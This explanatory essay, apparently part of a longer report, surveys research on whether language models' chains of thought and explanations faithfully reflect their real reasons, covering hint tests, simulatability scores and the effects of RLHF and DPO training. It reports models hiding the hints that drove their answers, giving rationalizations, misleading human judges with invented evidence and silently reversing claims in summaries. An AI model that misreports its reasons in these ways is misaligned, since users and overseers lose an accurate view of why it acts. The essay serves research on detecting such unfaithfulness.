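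Other evidence suggests that whether a model mentions a hint depends partly on whether it needs to write about the hint to use it. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) gave models correct hints for mathematics problems. The models acknowledged more than 80 percent of hints that were equations but often fewer than 10 percent of plain hints, although the plain hints improved their accuracy. A model probably has to work through an equation in writing to use it, while it can use a plain hint without writing anything about it. Models also leave out relevant information when no hints have been planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes chains of thought that give no false cause but omit important parts of the model's decision.

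Zaman and Srivastava tried to separate incompleteness from unfaithfulness with a measure that they call faithful@k. If a model sometimes omits the hint only because its account is short, they reason, then it should mention the hint in some of its other attempts. They ran each question 128 times. If n of the responses follow the hint and c of those mention it, then the chance that at least one of k responses mentions it is

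faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n, so the fraction is the chance that none of the k chosen responses mentions the hint. Suppose 100 responses follow the hint and 13 mention it. Then faithful@1 is 0.13 and faithful@16 is 0.91.

They tested three hints:

- **Professor:** the prompt states that a Stanford professor thinks a certain answer is right.
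- **Metadata:** the prompt contains the answer in a formatted tag, like a label in a computer file.
- **Black squares:** the prompt shows example questions with a black square beside each correct answer, and puts a square beside the hinted answer to the real question.

With the professor hint, the small model gemma-3-4b-it reached nearly 0.9 at sixteen responses, while two other small models stayed below 0.5. With the other two hints, extra responses made almost no difference for any of the three. Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model, improved with all three hints, and most with the professor hint.

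Zaman and Srivastava recognize that their measure might pick out only the few times a model happened to disclose the hint. They give two main reasons for doubting this, and neither is convincing. One is that the steady rise in faithful@k fits incomplete reporting better than chance. But faithful@k can never fall as k grows, so any model that occasionally mentions the hint will produce a rising curve, whatever the reason.

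Another argument is that if mentions happened at random, they would grow similarly for all three hints. But growth depends on how often a single response mentions each hint. When gemma-3-4b-it gave one response to each question, it mentioned the professor in 17 to 20 percent of the answers that followed him, and the metadata in less than 1 percent. Over sixteen independent responses, an 18 percent chance of a mention becomes about a 96 percent chance of at least one, and a half-percent chance becomes about 8 percent. The different starting rates are enough to explain why one curve climbs and the other stays nearly flat.

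The near-0.9 result may also be too high. Another language model judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint, and when the researchers checked 100 of its judgments by hand, only 36 percent of the acknowledgements it reported were real. It wrongly reported an acknowledgement in roughly one in ten of the responses that had none. If those errors were random, they alone would push the score above 0.8 at sixteen responses. They can't all have been random, since two models scored below 0.5, but they could account for part of gemma's result.

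Even if the figure is right, it matters little to someone who receives one answer. In the example of 100 responses, 87 readers would see an argument for the hinted answer and no sign of the hint. A researcher who reads sixteen responses may find the one that mentions the professor and learn that professors influence this model's answers. But a loan applicant gets one letter, and it doesn't help her if the influence is mentioned only in a version the lender never sent.

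Zaman and Srivastava have better evidence that chains of thought do more than justify an answer the model has already settled on. They took a chain of thought that a model had written after seeing the hint, but that did not mention it, and added it to the question without the hint. Suppose the model gave the professor's answer a 10 percent chance before the text was added and a 40 percent chance after. Then the text alone transmits 30 percentage points of the hint's influence. For the three small models, this effect was clearly above zero on every task they tried with the professor hint.

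So the text helped to produce the answer, but it could still hide the reason. For example, a clerk who knows which verdict her boss wants might write a memo that persuades a committee to reach it, without the committee ever learning about the boss. In one of the researchers' examples, a model that had been given a hint took the phrase "electrical path" to mean a physical path that nothing should block. A reader could spot the bad argument but could not tell from it why the model had made it.

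Zaman and Srivastava are right that a missing hint doesn't prove that the rest of a chain of thought is false. But in these tests the missing hint is always what changed the answer. An explanation that leaves out the hint without saying so isn't an honest simplification, even if every other reason it gives is accurate.

### Three ways to acknowledge an omission

Acknowledgements differ in how much they tell the reader. The operator could add any of these to "Crack growth and vibration":

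| Acknowledgement | What the operator adds |
|---|---|
| Blanket disclaimer | "This is a simplified account, and other factors may have contributed." |
| Named omission | "It leaves out a hundred small sensor readings." |
| Measured omission | "A hundred further readings add 6 of the 54 points, and without them the bridge stays open." |

If the score were 64, the readings would not change the outcome, and the operator could repeat the disclaimer and the named omission unchanged. But the measured omission would have to change to "A hundred further readings add 6 of the 64 points, and without them the bridge still closes." A resident who hears this learns the size of the omission and its direction, meaning how the outcome would differ without the missing factors.

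Critics can object that this criterion lets an acknowledgement of omissions excuse any account. A firm could put "other factors may have contributed" at the bottom of every letter and then give whatever reasons it liked. This is a good objection to blanket disclaimers. If the operator added one to summary C, the summary would still be a rationalization, because the disclaimer does not withdraw the claim that age was a reason. It also gives the resident no information about this decision, because it would fit any decision.

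The objection fails when a summary must state the measured effect of what it leaves out. For summary C, that statement would be "Factors other than age add all 54 points, and without them the bridge stays open." No one could believe both the original summary and this addition. The operator could lie about the numbers, but an expert with access to the system could catch the lie by removing the readings and running the system again.

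A statement of how much a summary leaves out can be short too. The operator can give one total for the omitted readings, whether there are a hundred or a million.

Language models have no table of points, but they can say which way something pushed their answer. The judge in Chua and Evans's test checked whether the response suggested that the model would have chosen differently without the professor's opinion. "Without the professor's opinion I would have answered Mississippian" meets that standard. "A professor favours the Hohokam" only mentions the opinion, although a keyword search would count it as an acknowledgement. A model can write either sentence without running the question again, so someone still has to check even an acknowledgement that states the effect.

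### Silence and half-truth

American securities law draws a distinction that helps to show which omissions mislead. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), investors sued a company whose subsidiary stored fuel oil. They complained that it had not told them how much of the storage was for No. 6 fuel oil, which has a high sulphur content. A disclosure rule required companies to report matters of this kind, and the investors argued that breaking it was fraud.

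The Court unanimously disagreed. The fraud rule at issue, Rule 10b-5(b), forbids making false statements and leaving out facts needed to keep statements already made from misleading people. It covers half-truths, which the Court described as "representations that state the truth only so far as it goes" (quoted in Baker and Dikkers, *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab*, 2024), but not pure omissions, where someone says nothing and the circumstances give that silence no particular meaning.

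If a system closes the bridge and gives no reason, the resident knows that she doesn't know why. If the operator tells her only "Crack growth and vibration," she will naturally conclude that those two things were enough to close it, which they were not. Arguing for the Hohokam answer without mentioning the professor misleads in the same way, because readers assume that the argument led to the answer. "Incomplete" is a fair description of a model that answers "Hohokam" and gives no reasons, but it is too mild for one that argues the case and leaves out what settled it.

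The Court decided only that investors could not treat silence as this kind of fraud. Regulators can still punish companies that break disclosure rules, and silence can still break other rules, such as Regulation B for lenders.

A half-truth is unlawful only if the omitted fact is *material*. Under the Supreme Court's test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would see it as significantly altering the "total mix" of information. For the bridge, the reasonable reader might be the engineer who plans the repairs. On the original morning, she would want to know that the bridge would have stayed open without the small readings, but at a score of 64 she probably wouldn't care.

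The removal test looks only at the system's output, so it can miss facts that are material to the reader's decision. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant who falls 20 points short, having lost 30 points for her income and 2 for her ethnicity. Only the income penalty was large enough to change the outcome, so a summary that mentions only income passes the test. But an honest summary should also mention that the lender marked her down for her ethnicity, because almost any applicant would think that important, and so would a regulator.

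According to Kramer Levin's *Supreme Court Resolves Circuit Split and Holds Pure Omissions Outside Reach*, the Court declined to explain when a half-truth is misleading. Testing AI systems for such omissions is hard because, as Shi and colleagues point out, the test's designer has to specify what the model should have said. A hint test avoids this difficulty only because the researchers planted the missing fact themselves.

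### The reasoning that companies show

Many people who use reasoning models never see the chain of thought. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), it said it would show users a model-written summary instead of the raw text. Its reasons included user experience and competitive advantage, and it acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages.

Developers who connect their software to Claude or to OpenAI's equivalent service get a summary of the model's reasoning, written by a separate and usually less capable model. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) compared these summaries with the hidden reasoning. For Claude models working on programming problems, the hidden reasoning was about five times as long as the summary. One summary left out all the mathematics and covered only the end of the reasoning, which dealt with how to format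 the answer.

The service also reports how long the hidden reasoning was, so a developer can work out how much text is missing, but not whether it matters. A summary could leave out four-fifths of the reasoning without losing anything important, yet omitting a single sentence about a professor could remove the reason for the answer. The results of Du and colleagues suggest that the model writing the summary can't easily tell which details are important.

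The final answer condenses the reasoning too, and here there are larger numbers. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, looked at 10,506 cases in which the 12 models had followed a misleading hint:

| Where words linked to the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Both chain of thought and answer | 32.4% |
| Neither | 11.8% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |

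In the 819 cases from GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, words linked to the hint appeared in 93 percent of the chains of thought and in none of the answers. These figures come from a keyword search, which probably exaggerates the gap. For the hint about an earlier conversation, one of the keywords was "consistent", so a chain of thought that called an option "consistent with the data" would count as mentioning the hint. Chains of thought are much longer than answers, so they are more likely to contain such accidental matches. Some of the answers may also have been too short to give any reasons, in which case they would not be half-truths.

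Publishing the full chain of thought would help less than these figures suggest. Gema and colleagues asked GPT-5.6-Luna, another OpenAI model, to judge how far a model had tailored its answer to the user's views, first from the prompt and answer alone, then with the chain of thought as well. With all three, it scored between 0.71 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The chain of thought added between 0.01 and 0.02 to the score when the clue was in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when the clue came from a tool.

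Users are also least likely to know about clues that come from tools. Someone who typed the professor's opinion into her question can run a hint test in reverse by deleting it and asking again. But if her assistant searched her emails before answering, she may not know that a message influenced the answer, or which message to remove.

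## Letting people predict what the system will do

Someone who can't rerun a system can still test a summary of its reasons by watching what the system does next. If growing cracks were part of the reason the bridge closed, it should reopen once engineers repair them. If the bridge closed because it was old, the repair should make no difference. Under the third criterion for an honest simplification, a summary that is true to a system's reasons should help its reader predict what the system will do in related cases. A summary's *simulatability* is how well it does this.

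Researchers can score such a test without knowing the system's real reasons, because the system's outputs show whether the reader predicted correctly. The test also works without a planted hint. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that hint tests will stop working as models improve, because better models follow misleading hints less often, and a model that ignores a hint has nothing to disclose. They cite Anthropic's statement, in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it had no viable test dedicated to the faithfulness of reasoning.

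### The first tests

In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed two tasks for measuring whether people can predict what a system will do, both of which Hase and Bansal describe in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). In *forward simulation*, a person sees a case and an explanation and predicts the system's output. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person sees a case, its output and an explanation, and predicts the output for a changed version of the case.

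People can do well on the forward task without understanding the system. A LIME explanation, for example, includes the probability the system gave to its answer, so a person can read the output off the explanation. Hase and Bansal therefore tested people on different cases from the ones they had seen explained. They also measured how well the same people predicted the system's outputs before seeing any explanations, and they balanced cases the system got right against cases it got wrong so that nobody could do well by simply giving the correct answer.

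One study tested how well 32 students could predict the outputs of two systems, one that judged whether film reviews were positive and one that guessed whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The students saw one of five kinds of explanation. Only two results were clear. LIME raised their accuracy on the income system by about 11 points, and a method that compares each case with a typical example raised their accuracy on cases that had been altered by about 10. But the study made twenty such comparisons, so chance alone would produce about one clear result. Students' ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones helped them.

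In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) applied the counterfactual task to language models' explanations of their own answers. If a model explains that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. In a real example, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork, but it also answered that pork belly was not hard to find there.

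Chen and colleagues measured an explanation's *precision*, the share of changed cases in which the reader's inference matched the model's answer. They counted only cases for which the explanation implied an answer, so a model could score well with explanations that implied very little. They therefore also measured *generality*, or how varied those cases were. On yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer, precision was about 80 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

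As a check, researchers made models defend answers the models had rejected. Precision fell from 83 to 38 percent, so the measure can detect a bad explanation. People's plausibility ratings could not do so reliably. Their correlation with precision was about 0.01, although different people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.39. This directly supports the distinction Jacovi and Goldberg drew between plausible and faithful explanations.

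### Scoring the three bridge summaries

Precision does not show how much of the reader's success came from the explanation, because she might have predicted the answers without it. Mayne and colleagues compare her accuracy with and without the explanation, and divide the improvement by the largest improvement that was possible. They call the result *normalized simulatability gain*, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

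A score of 1 means the explanation let the reader predict every case, 0 means it made no difference, and a negative score means she would have done better without it.

In the bridge example, suppose the resident knows that the bridge closed at a score of 54 and has to predict what the system would do with four altered versions of the bridge. If she has no summary and expects every version to close like the original, she is right about one of the four.

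| Altered bridge | Score | What the system does | No summary | Summary A | Summary B | Summary C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cracks repaired | 24 | Opens | Closes | Opens | Opens | Closes |
| Small readings at zero | 48 | Opens | Closes | Opens | Closes | Closes |
| Younger bridge | 54 | Closes | Closes | Closes | Closes | Opens |
| Vibration normal | 36 | Opens | Closes | Opens | Opens | Closes |
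| **Correct** | | | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Her accuracy without a summary is 0.25, so the most she could gain is 0.75. The scores are:

- **Summary A:** (1 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 1
- **Summary B:** (0.75 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.67
- **Summary C:** (0 − 0.25) / 0.75 = −0.33

Only Summary C misleads her. She expects the younger bridge to open and the others to stay closed, and she is wrong every time. The scores rank the three summaries in the same order as the removal test, but they also show how much the summaries differ.

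Summary B's score depends on how she reads it. "Crack growth and vibration" could mean that the system needed both to close the bridge or that either was enough. If she assumes either was enough, she will expect the bridge to stay closed after engineers repair the cracks, or when the vibration is normal. She then predicts only one version correctly, the same as without the summary, so B scores 0. Summary A avoids this ambiguity by stating that the bridge would have stayed open if any one of the three conditions had not been met.

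### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs of cases

In January 2026, Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from five families, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used six collections of records, on topics such as heart disease, job resignations and income, and a set of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. For each record, they asked a model for a verdict and an explanation. They then asked it for a verdict on a second record that differed from the first in at most two features.

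Five language models acted as readers, four of which were also among the 18. Each one predicted the second verdict from the first record and its verdict, once with the explanation and once without. There were 1,000 pairs from each of the seven sources. Explanations helped the readers predict all 18 models:

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
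| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

The first two rows show the lowest and highest scores in the study. The best explanations corrected roughly a third of the readers' mistakes. Larger Qwen models did better than smaller ones, but a small Gemma model outscored every proprietary model. The short explanations that the Qwen models wrote for users helped readers more than the models' full chains of thought, which were over five times as long. Mayne and colleagues think the important features may be harder to find in a longer text.

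No explanation could have recovered all of the missing two-thirds, because models do not always give the same answer to the same question. To measure this limit, the researchers ran two of the models repeatedly on each question and calculated the score of an ideal reader who always predicted the most common answer. For Qwen 3 32B, this reader would reach an NSG of 77.8 percent, compared with 35.6 percent for the explanations. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0 and 34.9 percent. Randomness therefore explains some of the shortfall, but most of it has other causes.

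An explanation counted as *highly misleading* if all five readers predicted wrongly after seeing it. This happened in 5.8 to 15.1 percent of cases for the ten models whose results the paper lists, most often for the smallest ones. Each reader was wrong about 20 percent of the time with the explanations. If their errors had been independent, all five would have been wrong in about 3 cases in 10,000, so their errors must have had a shared cause. That cause wasn't necessarily the explanation, because the count includes cases all five would have got wrong without it and cases where the model's second answer was a fluke.

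In one of these cases, a car with failed brakes could continue into a concrete barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that keeping the current course is generally better than swerving into a crossing. When the researchers swapped the genders, so that the women were in the car and the men were crossing, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices and also appealed to a principle of not taking action. In both versions, the two models chose the outcome in which the men died, which no one would have expected from the principle they stated.

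Mayne and colleagues chose this dilemma as an illustration, and each model answered each version only once. The answers are good evidence against the stated principle, since a model that followed it would have continued both times. They are weaker evidence that gender made the difference, which would take repeated runs to establish.

### Do people gain as much?

The readers in that study were all language models, but residents and loan applicants are people. Hong and Roth (2026) tested both people and language models in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* They took yes-or-no questions, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and altered them in several ways, for example by changing "car" to "sports car". Readers saw the model's answer to the original question and predicted its answer to the altered one, first without an explanation and then with one.

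Explanations raised a weaker language model's accuracy at predicting what the system would do by about 30 points, and a stronger one's by about 15. When 28 people tried the same task with explanations from GPT-4, their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent. Each percentage comes from about 700 guesses, so the two-point difference could easily be chance. Yet their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

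The explanations made people much surer of their predictions without making the predictions much better, which is troubling. One participant correctly predicted the model's answer to a question about dangerous jobs, then changed her mind after reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous work. She took the comparison to mean that the model would call police work dangerous, but it did not.

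The people's gain also depended on how the researchers altered the questions:

| How the question changed | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts added | 76% | 82% |
| Key term replaced by a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Background assumption reversed | 36% | 40% |
| "All" changed to "some", or similar | 82% | 84% |
| New question written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |

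The researchers would have reported a gain of 6 points if they had used only the first kind of question, and a loss of 2 if they had used only the last. Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that was also needed to answer the new question, such as who qualifies for free school lunches.

Language models were also poor substitutes for people here. The model's predictions matched the human ones about 60 percent of the time, while random yes-or-no guesses would match about half the time. Chen and colleagues had found instead that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but their participants had passed an exam and been told to infer only what the explanation logically implied. Ordinary readers do not limit themselves to such inferences, so the gains that Mayne and colleagues measured probably overstate what a resident would get from the same text.

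How much explanations help depends on the reader, even among language models. In the 18-model study, the two strongest readers gained about 5 points from explanations and the other three gained 11 to 12. The stronger ones already predicted nearly 80 percent of the verdicts correctly without explanations. The weaker ones often expected a verdict to change when it didn't, and explanations roughly halved the rate of this mistake. Some of the measured gain therefore came from making readers less likely to expect a change, and an explanation can do that without giving the real reason for the verdict.

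### Right predictions from the wrong reason

A false summary can also predict very well, as the rule "it closes old bridges" did in the town where only old bridges crack. Suppose that inspectors try out summary C on real bridges instead of altered ones. The region has 100 bridges, and the system closes every bridge with growing cracks and leaves the rest open. Old bridges are usually the cracked ones:

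| | Growing cracks (closed) | No cracks (open) |
|---|---|---|
| **Old bridges** | 45 | 5 |
| **New bridges** | 5 | 45 |

A reader who has no summary and expects every bridge to close predicts 50 of the 100 correctly. A reader who believes summary C expects the old bridges to close and the new ones to stay open, and predicts 90 correctly. The summary's NSG is therefore (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.8, compared with −0.33 on the four altered bridges.

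The summary is wrong about only ten bridges, the ones that are old without cracks or new with them. A reader who used it to plan her journeys would rarely notice the errors. The engineer would notice if she replaced an old bridge's railings and bearings to make it as good as new but left the cracks alone, because the system would still close it.

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, makes this argument about a different use of language models, accounting for people's choices. Wang separates three achievements that researchers often treat as one: predicting what someone will choose, producing a plausible rationale for the choice, and explaining it, which requires showing that the account matches what actually produced the choice. Someone who turns down a gamble may dislike losses, dislike risk, or have looked mainly at the worst outcome, and an account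 based on any of these could predict the refusal.

A good predictor that adds a persuasive story to each prediction would therefore pass the first two tests and look much like an explainer. Wang asks researchers to rule out such weaker alternatives. One way is to compare the account with a rationale that someone else wrote afterwards for the same choice. If that rationale does just as well, the original account's performance is no evidence that it gives the real reason.

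Mayne and colleagues ran a test of this kind on models' accounts of themselves. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same verdict, and checked how well the readers did. They used the three best models from each family:

| Family | NSG with own explanation | NSG with another family's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
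| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations did better in every family, and the difference is too consistent to be chance. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon resign. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on her having joined less than two years earlier, while Sonnet's focused on her low pay in a junior job, given her age and degree. For a similar employee with more education and three to five years at the company, GPT-5.2 changed its prediction and Sonnet didn't. All five readers predicted both outcomes correctly from each model's own explanation, and all five were wrong when the researchers swapped the explanations.

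But in the same table, an outsider's explanation produced 88 to 95 percent of the gain. Any capable model could have told readers most of what they learned, such as that people with short service are more likely to resign. This may still be true of the model they were predicting, because models that learned from similar text may rely on similar features, but the gain can't show that it is. Nisbett and Wilson made the same point about their students, whose reports about a novel matched the guesses of people who had not read the passage in question.

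Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found the same pattern with a different task. They asked three small models questions about passages, then had another language model predict the models' answers to further questions. Llama 3 8B's chain of thought raised the accuracy of predictions about Llama by 24.0 points, and about the other two models by 18.2 points on average.

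One example, a question about when the Office of Eastern Medicine opened, suggests why. The predictor first guessed 1890. After seeing the chain of thought, which included the fact that the passage mentioned only an Office of *Western* Medicine, it correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer. That fact is about the passage, so it would help predict how any careful reader would respond.

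They also tested explanations that did not use the model's own account. An attribution method found the sentence in the passage that most affected the answer, and a fixed template reported it: "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". This raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points. When a language model rewrote the selected evidence as smoother prose, which a company would probably prefer to show its customers, the gain was only about 2 points.

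### Choosing which cases to test

Summary C passes or fails depending on which bridges the inspectors choose, so the choice deserves as much attention as the score. Mayne and colleagues chose real records because artificial changes can produce impossible ones, and a model's decision about an impossible person doesn't reveal much about how it treats real people. When they applied Matton and colleagues' method to their own data, changing one concept at a time, the resulting records included an executive on less than $3,000 a month and a woman in her thirties who had gone through menopause after 40.

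But in real records, the features that usually occur together still do, and summary C passes tests on them for that reason. A pair of real bridges that differ in both age and cracks would count in its favour. Inspectors can get round the problem by searching the records for exceptions, like the ten bridges where age and cracks don't follow the usual pattern, and testing the summary on those separately. C has an accuracy of zero on those ten bridges.

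Changing two features at once also makes failures harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged that a white, never-married woman in a managerial job earned more than $50,000, and cited her occupation as the dominant factor. It judged that a Black, divorced woman with the same job and education did not. The explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status, but either or both could have changed the verdict.

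Across the income records as a whole, highly misleading explanations became more common when researchers changed features the model was supposed to use, such as education, but not when they changed someone's race, sex or age. On the breast cancer records, changing whether a patient had received radiation therapy raised the risk of a highly misleading explanation by 83 percent. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly had trouble describing how they used relevant features, and were not hiding prejudice.

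The size of the change matters too. Suppose engineers fill one small crack, which lowers the points for crack growth from 30 to 29. The score is 53 and the bridge still closes, as a reader with no summary would have predicted. A summary can't improve her prediction here, and if every case were like this one, the NSG formula would divide by zero. The formula is also unstable when she is nearly always right without a summary. If she gets 95 cases in 100 right without the summary and 93 with it, the summary's NSG is −0.4 because of a difference of two cases.

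Large changes create the opposite difficulty, because they test what the reader already knows. Mayne and colleagues take an example from Chen's work, in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. A reader can understand this explanation and still fail to predict the model's answer when it is asked whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, because she doesn't know what weight the model would give a dollar bill. When Mayne and colleagues let records differ in up to three features and then up to five, the NSG of Qwen 3 32B's explanations fell each time.

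If a model explains that omnivores can use chopsticks, a reader will expect it to say that pigs can. A model that wrongly classifies pigs as non-omnivores will say "no", which is consistent with its explanation, but a test of whether readers can predict its answers will count this as a failure. Chen and colleagues accepted this problem as a drawback of using human readers. The gap between the reader's knowledge and the system's widens as systems become more capable.

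Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that changes people would consider trivial, such as removing a comma, can also alter a model's answer. They want researchers to run each case several times and measure this sensitivity separately, to avoid blaming an explanation for failing to predict such effects.

### What an average can hide

Averages can hide a summary's worst failures. Gemma 3 12B had an NSG of 33.7 percent over all seven sources, among the better results in the study. On the moral dilemmas alone, it scored −30.4 percent, almost as bad as summary C on the four altered bridges. The negative score means that readers would predict its choices less accurately with its explanations than without them.

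Across all 18 models, explanations helped least on these dilemmas (average NSG 6 percent) and most on the diabetes records (43 percent). On a set of questions about social stereotypes, Mayne and colleagues measured an NSG of 9.4 percent for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9 percent for Gemma 3 27B. Matton and colleagues had found models leaving wealth and gender out of their explanations when those had changed the answer. Explanations have proved least useful for prediction on questions like these, where people are likely to care most about the true reasons.

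A rare exception can have almost no effect on an average. Suppose the bridge system also keeps a bridge open, whatever its score, when the mayor's convoy needs to cross, which happens on one morning in a thousand. A summary that leaves out this rule predicts the other 999 mornings correctly. It fails on the only morning when a bridge with growing cracks is open, and a resident who trusted the summary would drive across. Mayne and colleagues warn that a score like theirs may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. They suggest that developers could also use the score as a training signal, which would make any failures it misses more important.

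The test can also be unfair to an honest explanation. In one dilemma, each outcome killed five people and spared five, and the two groups differed only in gender. GPT-5.2 explained that it had chosen the first case "arbitrarily only to fulfill the requirement to choose". Even if that was a faithful summary, it would earn no credit, because no reader could use it to predict the next choice. Someone could check the explanation by asking the model the same question a hundred times. If it picked each case about equally often, the explanation would be accurate, but if it picked the first case 95 times, something other than chance was influencing the choice.

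## What training rewards do to explanations

A system trained on a score, such as the simulatability score of Mayne and colleagues, learns to write whatever scores well. Most chatbots have already been trained this way, with people's approval as the score.

The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those judgments. They then train the first model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

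### Why approval favours the better story

Suppose the bridge system learned to write its summaries from residents' ratings out of 10. On half of the mornings when it closes a bridge, the reason is a growing crack, and residents rate "the crack is growing" an 8. On the other half, it closes the bridge because of thousands of small readings. Residents rate an honest summary of that reason only a 4, because they can't picture it, but they rate "the bridge is old, and old bridges fail" an 8.

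A system that always gives its real reason averages 6 points, and one that always gives the best-sounding reason averages 8. Training therefore favours the best-sounding reason, although no resident meant to reward a false one.

Residents can check that the bridge is old, but not that its age led to the closure. Suppose an inspector could check this, and a false reason earned nothing when she caught it. If she caught a share p of false reasons, they would earn 8 × (1 − p) on average. On the mornings when the true reason earns 4, she would have to catch more than half of the false ones for the true reason to earn more. If the true reason earned 7, catching more than one in eight would be enough. So checks have to be more reliable when people like the true reason less.

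Rewarding explanations that people approve of doesn't always produce rationalizations. When the real reason is also the most convincing one, a system can give it without losing reward. Training might also change the system so that its decisions match its explanations. For example, a system rewarded for citing cracks might come to rely on cracks, and its summaries would then be true.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, gave a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, algebra problems along with a "math book" that contained the solution, and told it not to use the solutions. When they swapped the solution for one to an unrelated problem, accuracy fell by about 18 points, so the model had been using the book, though its explanations almost never mentioned this.

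The researchers then had the model write 16 answers to each problem and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Accuracy rose from 75.2 to 93.6 percent, while the share of answers that mentioned using the book fell slightly, from 2.7 to 1.7 percent. The benefit from having the solution also shrank slightly, from 18.8 to 15.0 points, so the reward model was mostly picking better answers.

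Their other test gives clearer evidence. The model had to choose "his" or "her" in sentences about people such as a toolmaker, without relying on stereotypes about jobs. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers raised the effect of the job on the model's choices from 7.6 to 20.9 points, but raised the share of answers that acknowledged the job only from 23.3 to 30.3 percent. The reward model could detect an open violation of the instruction but not a hidden one. To address this, the researchers also gave the reward model evidence of whether the forbidden information had affected the answer. This reduced misleading explanations in both tests, where the researchers knew which information to remove to check for an effect.

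### Learning to persuade people

Reward models only approximate human judgment, and people might be harder to fool. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write computer programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten student programmers had ten minutes to judge each program. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs.

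| Task | What the reward was based on | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | People's judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Users' general preferences between chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, although the outputs were barely more correct. After training, the question-answering model produced more consistent arguments for its wrong answers and more convincing made-up evidence, including statistics. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied on writing a few tests of their own, which wrong programs often passed. Models that Wen and colleagues rewarded for being correct misled people far less often, so the cause was rewarding outputs for looking correct, whether or not they were.

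Both models were small even for 2024, and the judges had little time. The arguments justified answers, so a judge with more time could have checked them against the passage, but no amount of time would have let her check an account of how the model reached its answer.

Later work looked at which stage of training causes models to mislead. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarize documents that were identical except for whether they stated a true or a false claim. They studied *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Before DPO, Tulu 3 70B reported 90.9 percent of the false claims on safety-related topics as written and reversed 6.2 percent without telling the reader. After DPO, it reported 36.3 percent as written and silently reversed 46.9 percent. It added visible hedges to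 only 4.9 percent.

A model may have good reasons not to repeat a false medical claim, but a reader who asked what the document said would be left believing it said the opposite. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that the pairs used in DPO labelled faithful reports of such claims as the rejected answers. The training stage before DPO also contributed, since it widened the gap between true and false claims in a controlled run without safety data. The study tested how models report documents, so it is only indirect evidence about how they report their own reasons.

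### How little an explanation needs to contain

Approval would be a better reward if readers ignored uninformative explanations. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used a placebo to test whether they do. One system forecast a household's weekly electricity use, and a language model turned the SHAP values for each forecast into prose. Judges then estimated the size of the forecast's error and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Some saw no prose, some saw the right explanation, and some saw the placebo, which was the explanation for a different week.

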